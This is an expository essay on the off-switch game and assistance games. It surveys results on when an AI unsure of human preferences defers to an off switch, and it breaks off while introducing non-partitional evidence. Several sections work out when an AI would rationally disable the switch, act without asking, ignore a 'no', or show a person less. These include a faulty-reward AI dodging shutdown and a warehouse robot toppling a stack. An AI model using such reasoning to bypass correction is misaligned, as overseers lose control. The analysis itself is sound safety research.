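# Does an AI that is unsure what people want still have reason to let them switch it off when preferences are seen only inexactly?

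## The argument that an uncertain AI should let itself be switched off

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model in which a machine has a plan and a person can stop it. The machine may carry out the plan, switch itself off, or let the person decide. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the model to argue that a machine working for a person's benefit, but unsure what would benefit them, has a reason to leave the off switch in that person's hands. The person knows something the machine does not, and their decision whether to press the switch conveys that knowledge. The argument resembles a theorem in decision theory, usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation. Both results depend on idealised assumptions. Good assumed that evidence arrives in an exact form, and Hadfield-Menell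 and colleagues assumed that the person knows what they want.

The worry behind the model is that almost any fixed goal gives a capable machine a reason to resist shutdown. Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers behind the game, put this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line Conitzer quotes along with the reasoning in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. A machine built to fetch coffee fails if someone switches it off halfway, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if it has no instinct for survival. Nate Soares and co-authors had earlier tried, in 2015, to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of that work was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

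Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes replacing a machine's fixed goal with the sole objective of realising human preferences. The machine would start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour would be its ultimate source of information about them. Uncertainty alone would make little difference, because a machine that could never learn more might as well pursue the average of its possible goals as if that average were fixed. Russell points out that this shortcut fails when more evidence may arrive, and a person reaching for the off switch provides such evidence.

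### Assistance games

The off-switch game belongs to a wider class of models that researchers now call assistance games. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game in which a human and a robot receive exactly the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter that only the human observes. Both players know the robot's initial probability distribution over the parameter's possible values, and the robot learns more by watching what the human does. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should make the coffee, without wanting coffee itself. The players differ only in what they know, so the robot is unlike an employee, whose interests may conflict with an employer's.

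In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. But a robot that initially considers every split of value equally likely, and assumes the person is acting as if alone, will conclude that paperclips are probably worth a good deal more than staples. It will then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person had instead made one of each, giving up 0.04 in reward, the robot would have inferred that the two were worth about the same to the person and made 50 of each, worth 50. What the robot infers from an action therefore depends on what the person would have done with other preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats it as a defining feature of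 the class that the robot's change of belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action it observed.

Later work has extended these games but kept the standard assumption that the human knows the objective. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which traces the idea to earlier work by Alan Fern and co-authors, moves from experiments with about ten possible goals to an environment with roughly 10^400. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which the person sends the shutdown command in the same message as their other preferences. Russell lists variants in which humans do not know their own preferences, but the original off-switch argument assumes that they do.

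### The game and its payoffs

Let U be the utility of a proposed action for the person, a number measuring how good its outcome would be for them. The AI does not know U, but it assigns a probability to each range of values U could take. Switching the AI off has utility 0 by convention, so a positive U means that the action is better for the person than switching the AI off.

The AI moves first. If it acts, the person gets U, whether or not they would have approved. If it switches itself off, they get 0. If it defers, it announces the action and waits for the person to respond. If they approve, the action goes ahead, and if they reject it, the AI switches off.

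| The AI's choice | Payoff if the person would approve | Payoff if the person would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | U | 0 |

These numbers are both the person's utility and the AI's payoff, so staying on has no value to the AI in itself. "Acting" covers every way of bypassing the person, such as cutting the wire to the switch or moving before anyone can object. The switch need not be literal. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that the model fits any situation in which an agent can hand a decision to a human.

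The AI may be uncertain about facts as well as about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that an AI could know a person's utility function perfectly but lack some fact about the world that the person has, and so choose a course of action the person knows would be disastrous. The game works the same way whichever kind of uncertainty causes the spread in U.

### Booking a hotel

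In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example of Russell's. Alice has an AI assistant that could book her into an expensive hotel. The assistant considers every value of U between −40 and 60 equally likely, so the average is 10. If booking and doing nothing were the only options, an assistant that maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average of the possible utilities) would book.

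If the AI asks first, Alice approves when U is at least 0. This has probability 0.6, and U averages 30 between 0 and 60. With probability 0.4 she rejects and the payoff is 0. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, against 10 for booking. The extra 8 comes entirely from the bookings that Alice stops. These have probability 0.4 and would have an average loss of 20, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

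Neth then makes the assistant much more confident. Its belief is now uniform between −10 and 90, so it assigns a probability of 0.9 to Alice liking the hotel. Booking has an expected value of 40. If the assistant defers, Alice approves with probability 0.9, and the booking is worth 45 on average when she does, so deferring has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

| Belief about U | Book | Probability of approval | Average U given approval | Average U given rejection | Defer | Gain over booking |
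|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 0.6 | 30 | −20 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0.9 | 45 | −5 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

For a uniform belief from −L to H, with an average of at least 0, asking gains L² / (2(L + H)) over booking. The gain shrinks with the square of the worst loss the AI thinks possible. If the assistant's belief ran from −5 to 95, the gain would be only 0.125. The case from −10 to 90 is a useful baseline because asking an infallible Alice is better than booking by only 0.5, on an expected value of about 40, and a small flaw in her answers could cancel that gain.

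### The theorem for an infallible person

The hotel example is an instance of a general result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person approves exactly when U is at least 0, deferring has at least as much expected utility as acting or switching off, whatever the AI believes about U. If the AI gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

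The proof takes a few lines. When the AI defers to such a person, the payoff is U if U is positive and 0 if it is negative, which is to say the larger of the two, max(U, 0). That is never less than U and never less than 0. An average over larger numbers cannot be smaller, so

E(max(U, 0)) ≥ E(U) and E(max(U, 0)) ≥ 0,

where E stands for the expected value under the AI's belief. The left-hand sides are the value of deferring. The right-hand sides are the values of acting and of switching off. For the strict version, note that max(U, 0) exceeds U wherever U is negative and exceeds 0 wherever U is positive. If both have some probability, both inequalities are strict.

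The proof holds whatever the shape or accuracy of the AI's belief. An AI that is badly mistaken about what Alice likes will still defer to her, provided it allows that it might be wrong. This is much of the argument's appeal. Neth describes the motivation as the difficulty of writing down a reward function that captures what people want, and if the person is infallible, the designers do not need to get the AI's starting beliefs right either. If the AI is certain that U is positive, deferring and acting are worth the same to it, so it has no reason to resist the person or to wait for them.

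Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the AI's incentive to defer when its belief about an action's value follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. They found that the incentive rises with the AI's uncertainty and falls as the action's expected value moves away from zero in either direction. With a standard deviation of 10, deferring beats the next best option by about 4 when the mean is 0, by about 0.8 when it is 10, and by less than 0.1 when it is 20.

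Making an AI more uncertain than its evidence warrants can strengthen its incentive to defer but make it less useful. The same researchers found this in a modified game where the AI receives a noisy observation of a customer's preferences. The AI was most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding uncertainty beyond that point reduced its value, more sharply when it had more actions to choose from. An AI that cannot tell good proposals from bad ones will offer the person poor ones.

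The theorem also compares deferring with only two alternatives, acting now and switching off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. In the second hotel case, an assistant that could learn U exactly from Alice's past reviews would also expect 40.5 without asking her, so asking would have no advantage over reading the reviews.

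### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information has non-negative expected value. Pettigrew (2024) traces the theorem's history in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. Janina Hosiasson published a proof in 1931, Frank Ramsey had the result in notes he never published, and David Blackwell extended it in 1951 in work that economists cite. Philosophers usually cite Good's 1967 paper.

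A *partition* is a set of propositions, called cells, of which exactly one is true in every possible state of the world. For example, "the forecast is for rain" and "the forecast is not for rain" form a partition. *Conditionalization* is the standard Bayesian rule for updating beliefs. Under this rule, an agent that learns a proposition C sets its new probability for each claim X to its old probability of X given C, which is the old probability of X and C together divided by the old probability of C.

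Good's theorem concerns someone who has to choose from a fixed set of acts and can first learn, without losing any utility, which cell of a partition is true. They conditionalize on that cell and then take the act with the highest expected utility. Judged by their beliefs beforehand, learning first is at least as good as choosing at once. It is strictly better if, given some cell with positive probability, the act they would have chosen at once is no longer the best. Learning must also leave the available acts and their utilities unchanged, and Neth notes that an assistant's question might itself change what Alice wants.

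The result is less obvious than it looks, because true evidence can lead someone to a worse choice. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so they would stay in. Suppose they learn that it is either sunny or windy. Going out now averages 10, so they go out, and if the day is windy they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by staying in. The theorem holds because gains outweigh such losses on average. If the person is going to learn either "sunny or windy" or "rainy", they will go out in the first case and stay in in the second. Beforehand, they expect ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 8, or about 9.3, compared with 8 if they learn nothing.

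For the proof, call the cells C₁ to Cₙ, and write p(C) for the probability of a cell and E(f | C) for the expected utility of an act f given that cell. For any act f,

E(f) = p(C₁) E(f | C₁) + … + p(Cₙ) E(f | Cₙ).

Within each cell, the act that is best given that cell does at least as well as f. Replacing f by the best act, cell by cell, can therefore only raise the sum:

p(C₁) maxg E(g | C₁) + … + p(Cₙ) maxg E(g | Cₙ) ≥ E(f),

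where maxg picks out the highest value that any available act g achieves. The left-hand side is the value of learning first. The inequality holds for every f, including the act that looks best now, so learning first is worth at least as much as choosing now. In short, the sum of the maxima is at least the maximum of the sums.

The first equation needs a partition because it splits the overall expectation into pieces and adds them back together, which works only if each state falls into exactly one piece. If the weather evidence could be "sunny or windy" or "windy or rainy", the two probabilities would add up to 4/3, because the windy state would count twice. The partition also ensures that the agent receives a piece of evidence in exactly the states where that evidence is true, so that probabilities given the evidence are also the right probabilities given that the agent has received it.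 This no longer holds when pieces of evidence overlap, as they may well do for an AI with only a rough view of what a person wants.

Good's theorem also has limits that come from the agent rather than the evidence. Neth argues that it fails for agents who give extra weight to the worst outcomes, have imprecise probabilities, or are not certain that they will conditionalize. The last of these is hard to rule out in a real machine, since exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general. If there is any positive probability that the agent will fail to conditionalize, then there is some decision in which refusing free information maximises expected utility.

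### Binding and advisory deference

In the off-switch game, the evidence is the person's answer. Approval and rejection form a partition, since the AI always gets exactly one of them. Neth shows why the theorem about deferring can still differ from Good's theorem applied to this evidence. Good's agent can choose any of its original acts after learning something, whereas an AI with a working off switch loses some of those acts if the person rejects its plan. If Alice rejects the hotel, for example, the assistant cannot book it anyway.

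An AI can defer to a person in two ways. In *binding deference*, the person's answer takes effect without any further decision by the AI, as with a working off switch. In *advisory deference*, the AI learns the answer, updates its beliefs, and then decides for itself. Good's theorem is about advisory deference, but the case for an off switch requires binding deference.

Write A for approval and R for rejection. The values of the options are then:

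- acting: p(A) E(U | A) + p(R) E(U | R)
- switching off: 0
- binding deference: p(A) E(U | A)
- advisory deference: p(A) max(E(U | A), 0) + p(R) max(E(U | R), 0)

Subtracting the value of acting from that of binding deference leaves −p(R) E(U | R). Subtracting the value of switching off leaves p(A) E(U | A). As long as both answers have some probability, this gives a test in two parts:

1. Binding deference is at least as good as acting exactly when the expected utility of the action, given rejection, is not positive.
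2. It is at least as good as switching off exactly when the expected utility of the action, given approval, is not negative.

The AI has reason to leave the switch alone when both parts of the test hold. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula, the incentive to do so is the smaller of the two differences. Their theorem follows because a person who approves exactly when U is at least 0 never approves a harmful action or rejects a beneficial one, so neither part can fail. The test requires no assumptions about the person, so it also applies to people whose answers are sometimes wrong.

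In the second hotel case, the average of U is −5 given rejection and 45 given approval, so both parts of the test hold. An assistant free to ignore Alice's answer would follow it anyway, so advisory deference is also worth 40.5. In general, the freedom to overrule the person makes advisory deference worth more to the AI than binding deference when the test fails, and the two are worth the same when it passes.

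An off switch gives the assistant a reason to defer only if the person's answer is connected to U. A switch that trips at random has no such connection, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to a lightning strike. Suppose that in the second hotel case the switch goes off with probability 0.1 regardless of what Alice wants. The expected utility of booking is still 40 after the switch trips, so the first part of the test fails. Binding deference is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36, less than the 40 from booking outright, so the assistant has a reason to disable the switch. With advisory deference, it would ignore the trip, book, and expect 40.

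Under Good's assumptions, advisory deference is never worth less than acting or switching off. The AI therefore has no reason to refuse to listen, but it could still hear "no" and go ahead. Neth fairly calls this guarantee "cold comfort", since an off switch that works only when the AI agrees hardly serves its purpose.

The two kinds of deference also differ in how much the AI's reading of the answer matters. In the binding version, it has no effect on the outcome. Once Alice controls the switch, her rejection turns the assistant off even if the assistant completely misunderstands it. (If a faulty line turns her "no" into a "yes" before it reaches the switch, that counts as a wrong answer from Alice.) The AI's expectations about how she will answer still matter, because the test uses them. In the advisory version, the AI acts on the beliefs it has after the answer, so a mistake in forming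 them can lead it to the wrong act.

The person's self-knowledge matters in both cases because it determines how well approval and rejection separate good actions from bad ones. A better switch or a more careful listener cannot recover information that the answer never contained. According to Conitzer, any scheme of this sort requires people to judge well whether the AI should be shut down and to act on that judgement. If Alice cannot tell whether the hotel would be good for her, she will sometimes say "no" when she would have enjoyed it, and the average of U given rejection will rise from −5 towards the assistant's prior average of 40. Once this average passes zero, an assistant that maximises her expected utility does better to book without asking.

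## When the person's answer may be wrong or poorly informed

It takes very few wrong answers to reach that point. Neth works out how few in the hotel case where the assistant's belief about U is uniform between −10 and 90. Suppose that Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants with probability e, whatever the stakes. She then rejects a hotel she would like with probability e, and approves one she would dislike with the same probability. If the assistant defers, a good booking (probability 0.9, average value 45) goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and a bad one (probability 0.1, average value −5) goes ahead with probability e. Deferring is therefore worth

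0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 + 0.1 × e × (−5) = 40.5 − 41e.

Booking without asking is worth 40, so the assistant does better not to ask once e exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

Real people could easily be that unreliable. Neth's examples include a noisy line that turns some of Alice's yeses into noes, and Alice lying, answering strategically, or deceiving herself about what she likes. Self-deception is harder to deal with than a noisy line, which an engineer might fix.

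The threshold is so low because missing a good hotel is much worse for Alice than booking a bad one. With e at 2%, about 84% of her rejections are correct. But a correct rejection leaves her only 5 better off on average, while a mistaken one leaves her 45 worse off. A hotel she has rejected is therefore still worth about 2.8 to her on average. Binding deference is at least as good as acting only if that average is zero or less, which here requires that at most one rejection in ten be mistaken.

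A similar calculation works for any belief about U. Let G be the expected gain from the action, counting harmful outcomes as 0, and let L be the expected harm, counting beneficial outcomes as 0. Acting is worth G − L, and deferring to someone with a fixed error rate e is worth (1 − e)G − eL. Deferring is at least as good as acting when

e ≤ L / (G + L).

In the case above, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5. For the less confident assistant, whose belief runs from −40 to 60, G is 18 and L is 8, so it would defer to Alice even if she were wrong 30% of the time. If the belief runs from −5 to 95, the assistant would defer only if she were wrong less than 0.3% of the time. As Neth points out, for any error rate above zero, a confident enough assistant would not defer.

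### Why Good's theorem still holds

The evidence is still exact when Alice is unreliable, because her two possible answers form a partition. If the line is noisy, the assistant learns "that sounded like a yes" and conditionalizes on exactly that. Ordinary conditional probabilities can represent the doubt about how well her answer tracks U. Good's theorem therefore still applies to advisory deference, which in the table is never worth less than booking.

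| Error rate | Average U given rejection | Book without asking | Binding deference | Advisory deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 1% | −0.8 | 40 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| 2% | 2.8 | 40 | 39.7 | 40 |
| 5% | 11.1 | 40 | 38.5 | 40 |
| 10% | 20 | 40 | 36.4 | 40 |

At error rates of 2% or more, the assistant would book whatever the person answered. The information is worth nothing to it but does no harm. But binding deference stops the assistant from booking after a "no", an option worth 0.32 to it at an error rate of 2%. Neth concludes that an agent can value information and still have reason not to defer, so the analogy with Good's theorem supports less than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested.

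Designers might try to avoid this problem by building an AI that is certain people never send misleading signals, but Neth doubts that they could build one or that anyone would want it. An AI with such a naive view of human psychology would do badly at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, and people would be unlikely to use it for anything critical.

### Should an AI obey a fallible person?

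An obvious objection is that the assistant has done nothing wrong. Alice sometimes gives answers that go against her own interests, and the assistant expects her to be better off if it ignores them, so it is unclear why anyone would want it to obey her anyway. Neth grants that this reasoning looks acceptable from the outside, as long as the assistant started with a reasonable prior (its probabilities before hearing from Alice).

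Whether the assistant asks Alice now depends on that prior. Suppose Alice would hate the hotel, with a U of −8, and her error rate is 2%. An assistant whose belief runs from −40 to 60 will ask her, and she will stop the booking 98% of the time, but one whose belief runs from −10 to 90 will book without asking. If she were infallible, both would ask. The original argument was meant to spare designers from writing down the right reward function, but Neth replies that the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down.

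In Russell's higher-stakes example, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. In Neth's version, the AI is fairly confident that people would accept this and not quite certain that asking would reveal what they really want, so it goes ahead without asking. High stakes alone do not make an AI behave like this. If it gave a 1% probability to people losing 4,000 from the plan and 99% to their gaining 50, then L would be 40 and G 49.5, and it would consult anyone whose error rate was below about 45%. An AI is dangerous when its prior leaves out the disaster or makes it so improbable that it hardly affects the AI's decision.

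Neth does not estimate how often an AI would fail to defer in practice, but argues that one failure could be catastrophic if its effects were irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common to assume failures would be extremely rare. The 1.2% figure is less robust than the general point because it assumes Alice is as likely to err about a hotel she would love as about one she barely cares about. Someone who erred mostly about hotels she barely cares about would lose much less from her mistakes.

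### Earlier results on imperfectly rational people

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI that is certain of an action's value, U, has reason to defer only if the person is rational. For instance, if the AI is certain that an action is worth 10, deferring yields 10 if the person allows the action and 0 if the person rejects it, so any chance of rejection lowers the expected value. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is certain enough about what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

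For an AI that is uncertain, they modelled the person as *noisily rational*. Such a person approves an action of utility U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone they are. As β approaches 0 the person becomes infallible, and as it grows without limit their answer becomes a coin toss. With β at 10, they approve an action worth 10 about 73% of the time and an action worth 50 about 99% of the time, so mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise.

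If the AI's belief about U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, there is a neat formula for its incentive to defer:

incentive = σ² × E(π′(U)) − |μ| × Pr(correction).

Here π′ is the slope of the approval curve, or how fast the probability of approval rises with U. A "correction" is an answer that goes against the AI's best guess, so when μ is positive, a correction is a rejection. The proof uses a standard identity for normal variables, E(U π(U)) = μ E(π(U)) + σ² E(π′(U)). The left-hand side is the value of binding deference. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from the value of deference leaves σ² E(π′(U)) − μ(1 − E(π(U))), where 1 − E(π(U)) is the probability of a rejection. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, and the proof works the same way.

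The term that counts against deferring, |μ| × Pr(correction), is what the AI would expect to lose if corrections came at random, regardless of U. The other term is what it gains from the link between the person's answers and U, and this gain grows with the AI's uncertainty. If μ is 0, a noisily rational person is always worth consulting, however error-prone they are. If μ is far from 0 and σ is small, even moderate noise can remove the incentive to defer, as it does for the car with the toddler. Deferring can be best only if approval becomes more likely, on average, as U rises. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* later extended the analysis beyond this model of human error.

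In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders and can disobey any of them, a repeated form of advisory deference. They proved that a robot that chooses the best action given all the orders so far does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person is rational. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the correct orders. More error-prone people gained more from this in the end, but the robot took longer to learn from their orders.

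### When the AI's own model is wrong

The results on disobedience assume that the robot has a correct model of the person. Milli and colleagues also tested robots with faulty models, in simulations where the value of an action depended on ten features. Robots missing some of these features disobeyed more than they should have, and people could have done better with a robot that simply followed orders. Robots that tracked extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than a robot with the true model, which is the safer error, and they still did better than one that simply followed orders.

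One common way to estimate a person's preferences is to pick those that make the person's orders most probable. A robot that uses this method should follow nearly any first order it receives, and Milli and colleagues suggested a check based on this. The robot can obey for a while and count how often its estimate, based on a single order, would have led it to obey that order. A low count suggests that something is missing from its model, and the robot should go on obeying. In a simulation with ten trial orders, robots whose models lacked features did better with this check than without it. The researchers advised aiming for robots that choose intelligently when to obey, but making sure in the meantime that they err on the side of obedience.

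*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a more serious kind of fault. (CIRL, for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) An AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. With probability 0.1, a sign error in the AI's reward function makes it value the −50 outcome at 54. It then prefers the risky action whatever it believes about the person, so nothing they say can change its choice. In 5% of cases, the AI has this error and the risky action results in a loss of 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The other 95% of cases are worth at most 2 each, so they contribute at most 1.9 and cannot make up for the loss.

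Letting the person order a shutdown partway through does not help if the AI can decide whether to comply. The faulty AI expects a value of at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. The theorem for an infallible person holds even when the AI's beliefs are badly mistaken, but Carey's AI differs from the one in that theorem. It assigns zero probability to the risky action being harmful and allows up to a 1% chance that the person will choose at random, so it can only conclude that a shutdown order is a mistake.

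Carey then hard-codes the AI to shut down on command. The person can now order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky path instead. This yields 1 from a sound AI and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But hard-coding ensures deference only if the AI cannot avoid the switch. If the faulty AI can reach its goal by a route that avoids the point where the switch works, it will, and the game's expected value is negative again.

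### A rational person who knows less than the AI

A person who reasons well and knows what they want can still give a wrong answer if the AI has information they lack. The original game leaves this out by assuming that the person knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In this version, the person and the AI each privately observe the state of the world, and each may see things the other misses. The AI then has the same three choices as before. The two still share a single payoff, asking does not reduce it, and the person is perfectly rational.

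In their main example, someone wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The available code is equally likely to suit the older version ("legacy") or the newer one ("modern"), and only the AI knows which. Legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0, but modern code crashes version 1.0. Not running the code has a payoff of 0, and running it has the following payoffs.

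| Version (seen by the person) | Legacy code (seen by the AI) | Modern code (seen by the AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. Someone with version 1.0 faces an average of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses. Someone with version 2.0 faces an average of (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and approves. Overall, always asking is worth 1.

The AI can do better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code. Running legacy code yields an average payoff of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. When the code is modern, the person approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, which Garber and colleagues show is the best that any pair of policies can achieve. An AI that maximises the person's payoff will therefore sometimes act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

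The legacy column shows why. With legacy code, a person who does not know what kind of code it is refuses when running it would be worth 3 and approves when it would be worth −1, so their answer is wrong both times. They have followed the averages correctly, but the averages include modern code, and the AI already knows that this code is not modern. In terms of the test for binding deference, the expected utility of running legacy code is positive given rejection and negative given approval.

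If the AI could tell the person which code it had, always deferring would be optimal again, and the average payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the AI's observations add nothing to what the person can already see, some optimal pair of policies has the AI always defer. They also prove that if the person's observations add nothing to the AI's, some optimal pair has the AI never defer. The first result extends the original theorem, because the person has to know only as much as the AI, not everything that matters.

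### When extra information lowers deference

These two extremes suggest that an AI should defer more when the person knows more or the AI knows less. Garber and colleagues found counterexamples to both claims. One counterexample has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely kinds of code, A and B.

| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
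| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Giving the person more information can lead the AI to consult them less. Suppose the person sees only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. If it begins with 1, running the code has an average payoff of −0.75, so they refuse. If it begins with 2, they approve. The AI does best to ask about both kinds of code, for an overall average payoff of 1. Now suppose the person sees the full version number. Running version 1.1 has an average payoff of +0.5, so they start to approve it, which is right for code B but wrong for code A. The AI now does best to run code A without asking and consult the person only about code B, which raises the overall average to 4/3.

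Garber and colleagues illustrate the other direction with an AI that fixes bugs for a programmer who is either a novice or an expert. The AI sees the number of bugs, and the programmer knows their own skill level. All six combinations of bug count and skill level are equally likely.

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

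An AI that can tell the three levels apart asks when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many, since even an expert then benefits. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", it has to choose the same action for both. Across those two cases, going ahead is worth 2 on average and asking is worth 1.75, so it asks only when there are few bugs. Making the AI less informed therefore makes it less deferential and lowers the average payoff from 11/6 to 5/3.

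In both examples, better information raises the payoff. Garber and colleagues prove that when both parties play optimally, better information either raises the expected payoff or leaves it unchanged. This is a two-agent counterpart of Good's theorem. The result does not determine how often the AI asks, because better information lets the pair choose better which states to carry out the action in, and that may require more asking or less.

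Communication has equally irregular effects. If either party can report everything it has seen, the other can safely make all the decisions. With limited messages, however, an AI that can say more may defer less. Garber and colleagues give an example in which the AI has three possible observations. It always defers when it can send no information or can report its observation fully. With a choice of two messages, deferring only rarely ties with always deferring as the best policy, and a slight increase in one payoff makes deferring rarely strictly better. In another of their examples, taking away the person's ability to send a single yes-or-no message reduces how often the AI waits for them from two times in five to one in five.

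These policies maximise the person's payoff, even though the AI sometimes bypasses the person. Garber and colleagues argue that this bypassing still matters because the payoff may not capture everything the person cares about. If it doesn't, an AI that avoids the switch to increase the payoff may be doing harm. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### What being asked tells the person

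In the file-deletion game, a person who knows the AI's policy can infer from being asked that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also considered a person who ignores this clue and approves whenever the average payoff is positive given only their own observation. The AI still bypasses such a person in the examples above, so the failures do not depend on subtle coordination between the person and the AI.

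More information can harm a person like this. Garber and colleagues give an example with three situations, in which the AI observes either A or B and all six combinations of situation and observation are equally likely.

| Situation | AI observes A | AI observes B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the person can identify the situation, they approve only in situation 1, since situation 2 has an average of −0.5. The overall payoff is 1/3. If they can only distinguish situation 3 from the other two, they approve in both 1 and 2, where the average is +0.25. The AI then asks when it observes A and switches itself off when it observes B, which raises the payoff to 1/2. An AI that controlled what this person could see would therefore have a reason to show them less. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because the person fails to update on the fact that the AI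 chose to ask.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case in which the same failure leads to an accident. A warehouse robot plans to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but its human operator cannot see this. For her, the plan is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. She puts the probability of a hazard at 0.3, so her expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would let the robot proceed if it asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the stack topples.

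If the operator took the question as a sign of danger, she would stop the robot, and asking would be worthwhile. Tong shows that this can happen over repeated rounds, as the operator learns from outcomes and from the robot's questions. Part of the problem is that the robot can only proceed or ask in this game, whereas in the original off-switch game it could also switch itself off.

### A dilemma for provable guarantees

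Neth presents the failure with misleading signals as part of a dilemma for anyone who hopes to prove that an AI will defer. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to what people want and certainty that the AI will conditionalize, make a proof possible, but real systems may not satisfy them. Weaker assumptions cover more systems but let us prove very little. Neth allows that some assumptions might be realistic and still strong enough for a proof, but doubts that anyone knows enough about future AI to identify them.

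*Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, gives conditions under which an AI in an assistance game is sure to shut down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to. Two of the conditions are that the person never requests an unneeded shutdown and that the AI knows what the person has observed. Alice violates the first condition at any error rate above zero. Garber and colleagues prove a guarantee for an AI that has nothing to add to the person's knowledge, but it is hard to apply to very capable AIs, where it matters most, because they are likely to see things that people miss.

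*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) drops a different assumption, that the AI has a single utility to maximise. It proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Nate Soares and co-authors' conditions for accepting correction across a class of problems in which the AI can shut down or tamper with its own reward. It instead proposes a strict ranking of separate objectives, with safety above the task, so that no gain on the task can justify resisting shutdown. Such an AI would leave its off switch alone because of the ranking, not because it was unsure what people wanted.

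## An unmarked clock: an AI that sees only roughly what a person wants

In every case so far, the AI could tell which answer it had received. Even when the line to Alice was noisy, the assistant knew whether it had heard something like a yes or something like a no. Neth notes in a footnote that Good's theorem can fail when evidence does not form a partition, and that defenders of the off-switch argument need to check whether this matters for AI. It might matter for an AI that gets only a rough impression of what Alice wants from her face or tone of voice, and cannot tell exactly which impression it got.

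### The clock

The standard example of such evidence comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) describes an unmarked dial with a single hand that can point in any of many evenly spaced directions. Someone looking at it from far away can rule out most positions but cannot tell the true one from those close to it. The *margin for error* is the distance from the true position within which they cannot rule a position out.

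Suppose the margin is one position and the hand is at 53. The viewer can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. If the hand were at 52, they could tell only that it was at 51, 52 or 53. These two sets of possibilities share 52 and 53 but are not the same. Evidence that overlaps only partly in this way is *non-partitional*.

The viewer therefore cannot tell which evidence they have. When the hand is at 53, they cannot rule out 52, where their evidence would be different. Each position produces a range of the same length centered on that position, so no two positions produce the same range. If the viewer could identify their range, they could find its midpoint and read the hand exactly, but they cannot see well enough to do that.

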